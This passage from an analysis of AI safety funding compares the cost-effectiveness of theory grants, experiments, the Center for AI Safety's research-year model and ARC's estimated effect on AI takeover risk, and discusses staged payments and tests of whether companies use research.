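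The choice between theory and experiments depends most on how much a theorem reduces risk if it is used. If it reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.2, the non-profit's score falls to 0.016 and experiments rank first. Theory and experiments tie when a theorem that is used reduces risk by nearly three times as much as an experimental finding that is used.

A funder who is very unsure how much a used theorem reduces risk should average over the plausible values rather than pick one in the middle. If the reduction is equally likely to be 0.02 or 2 percentage points, the average is 1.01, about five times the figure in the table, and small theory grants then score 0.084. Great uncertainty can therefore favour theory, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the optimistic case, which nobody can check in advance. The funder should also allow for an optimistic case for experiments.

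The additional share may change soon because a lot of money is entering the field. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports an award sixteen times the size of this budget, and Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, with a $36 million grant. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of such money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. If other funders would have replaced half of the non-profit's additional research, its score would fall to 0.016, just below that of the small theory grants.

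The chance of use varies between non-profits. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a new non-profit that aims to do for AI safety what precise definitions did for cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, who worked on undetectable backdoors, founded it with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to do so. RESI plans to test promising designs in real systems and hopes that visitors will take its ideas to AI companies. If this raised the chance of use from 10 to 20 per cent, a non-profit like the one in the table would score 0.064. RESI also plans to involve economists and lawyers, so a theory non-profit can be interdisciplinary too.

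### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned a more detailed calculation of this kind, measured in quality-adjusted research years. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one such year as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity and stays in the AI profession. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models resist inputs designed to fool them.

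The model counts an hour from a professor as ten hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist's hour. It then subtracts the research that would have happened without the programme.

In the simplest example, $200,000 pays for a programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who become scientists start work two years later and continue until year 60. Without the programme, none of their research would be relevant to safety. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

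The full model also allows for differences in ability, relevance and productivity, and for people leaving the field. It produces these results:

| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
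| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

In the model, undergraduate stipends look about 70 times as good as the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme. The fellowship also had aims outside AI safety, but the model includes only its benefits for technical safety research.

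One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 years because of two large weights. The scientist studies hidden backdoors (trojans), which the Center considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The model also assumes the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher. Multiplying the two weights gives 100, and small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce it to 84. Without the ability weight, the scientist would produce 17 research years per $1 million, slightly fewer than the summer course.

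The same calculation applies to a theory grant. Suppose a new postdoc costs $121,000 a year, is a scientist of average ability and does a third of a year of additional safety research. With the same adjustments for timing and productivity, $1 million buys 8.3 × 1/3 × 0.84 = 2.3 research years for each unit of relevance. The tenfold weight raises this to 23. To match the scientist's 170, the theorist's topic would have to be about 74 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, or the theorist would have to be unusually able too.

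The model's developers acknowledge that the final benefit could differ by a factor of about 1,000 between two plausible views of relevance. They describe their inputs as first-pass guesses, most made after "a short moment of thought". They also could not discuss the Atlas figures with its main organisers, who were too busy.

In the comments, one reader could not see how funding a single scientist for a year could produce 84 research years, and the developers confirmed that the tenfold weights explained most of that figure. Another found that every ability setting in the published code equaled one, and could not tell where the tenfold ability came from. A third asked whether the Center had changed its spending because of the results, and which inputs rested on evidence, such as surveys of participants, rather than on the Center's own views.

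The model also discounts the value of research by 20 per cent for each year of delay, mainly because early work can shape a growing field. Research done eight years from now is therefore worth 17 per cent as much as research done today. Before adjustments for delay, productivity and people leaving AI, the undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 per $1 million instead of 340.

### Christiano's estimate for ARC

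In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting both that chance and smaller ways ARC might help, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

If all the benefit came from the 10 per cent chance, success would have to reduce the risk by about a fifth on average, since 10% × 20% = 2%. He thinks success would cut the risk by a lot. He also thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC is meant to be a backup for that case.

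At 2024 spending levels, $10 million would have run ARC for about 27 months, or METR, which tests AI models and used to be part of ARC, for about 15. ARC spent about $4.5 million on its own work that year, and METR spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The ARC figure leaves out a $4,553,935 payment to METR that appears in ARC's tax filings, because it was not a cost of ARC's research. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists the payment's purpose as "program spin-off", and Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* shows it as the only grant ARC made in 2024.

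If "the next few years" means three, ARC would spend $13.5 million at its 2024 rate. Dividing Christiano's 0.4 percentage points by that gives 0.3 points per $10 million, nine times the illustrative figure for a theory non-profit. But ARC plans to grow, and if it spent twice as much for the same benefit, the figure would be 0.15 points.

Christiano leads ARC and was recruiting for it when he gave these estimates, so a funder should expect him to be optimistic. But he also gave ARC a 90 per cent chance of missing its main goals, and he has other ways to work on AI risk. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). A commenter, Buck, was also "glad ex ante about ARC's work", meaning he thought it worth trying whatever the outcome (quoted in Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). He may not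 be independent of ARC, whose filing lists a Buck Shlegeris on its board.

As a rough check, if there were fifty projects as good as ARC and each reduced the remaining risk by 2 per cent, together they would lower it from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. At ARC's 2024 rate of spending, they would cost $675 million over three years, which is very little for so large a reduction. But Christiano thinks ARC is an exceptional opportunity, so there may not be fifty like it, and his estimate may also be too high.

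The figure is an average over ARC's whole budget, while a new grant adds to money ARC already has. If other funders would cover ARC's basic costs anyway, the new grant pays only for its next few hires, who might achieve more or less per dollar than the existing staff. A funder should ask Christiano what ARC would do with another $1 million and what it would drop without that money.

### Paying in stages

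Christiano thinks a failure at ARC may well become apparent within 6 to 12 months, so a funder could pay in stages. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of success and needs $10 million, spread evenly over four years, and half of all failures are apparent by the end of the first year. The funder would stop 45 per cent of such projects after the first year and save $7.5 million on each.

| How the funder pays | Average spending per project | Chance of success | Spending per success |
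|---|---|---|---|
| All four years, with no review | $10 million | 10% | $100 million |
| Review after a year | $6.6 million | 10% | $66 million |
| Review, with six months' pay after a stop | $7.2 million | 10% | $72 million |
| The same, but the review wrongly stops one in five good projects | $7.1 million | 8% | $88 million |

A project that passes the review has an 18 per cent chance of success, nearly twice its chance at the start. Six months' pay adds little to the cost and should make it easier to hire people for a project that might end early. It also makes researchers less afraid to admit failure. Braun argues that jobs and funding already favour unambitious safety research, and a funder who punished every failed project would make this worse.

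The review needs a target agreed by both sides at the start, such as matching sampling on ARC's 432-parameter network. If ARC misses that target but has a convincing new method, the funder could extend the deadline once. Without a limit on extensions, a promising explanation could keep a failed project going for years.

Resolution's grant has different conditions. It provides $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and how much computing Resolution needs. These conditions keep Coefficient Giving from paying for growth that doesn't happen, but they don't by themselves require it to stop funding a research idea that has failed.

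Fast progress in AI makes early reviews more valuable, because results that arrive in the fourth year of a grant may be too late. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows.

A funder who promises later payments can protect grantees if AI companies crash by keeping that money in cash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years, and how badly this would hurt safety funding. Chen suspects that several major funders depend heavily on AI investments. One respondent quoted an estimate from Claude that the chance of such a loss is 10 per cent, and thought the true chance might be higher.

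### Testing whether anyone will use the results

Problems set by safety teams could help show how likely research results are to be used. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is a partial example. It lists safety questions about models with public weights and offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service. Applicants may propose other questions, and the credits help with experiments but do not pay a theorist's salary.

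A funder could ask safety teams at several companies to write a total of twenty theoretical problems and state what they would change if someone solved each one. At $50,000 a problem, this test would cost $1 million. If each solution had a 20 per cent chance of being used, the probability that the companies used none of the twenty would be only about 1 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, that probability would be 36 per cent. Twenty unused solutions would therefore be strong evidence for the lower figure. The test might still overstate how often companies use theory in general, because they would have chosen the problems themselves.

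Suppose the chance of use for small theory grants is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent. The grants would then score 0.003 or 0.067, an average of 0.035, which is slightly above the non-profit's 0.032. If the funder knew which chance was correct, it could choose the better option in either case and average 0.049. Paying $1 million for the test would leave $9 million, enough for an average of 0.044, which is 27 per cent more than the 0.035 it would expect without the test.

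But waiting a year for the answer would remove nearly all of this gain. With the Center for AI Safety's 20 per cent discount for each year of delay, the score would fall from 0.044 to 0.036. The funder would do better to run the test during the first year of grants and use the results to decide which to renew.
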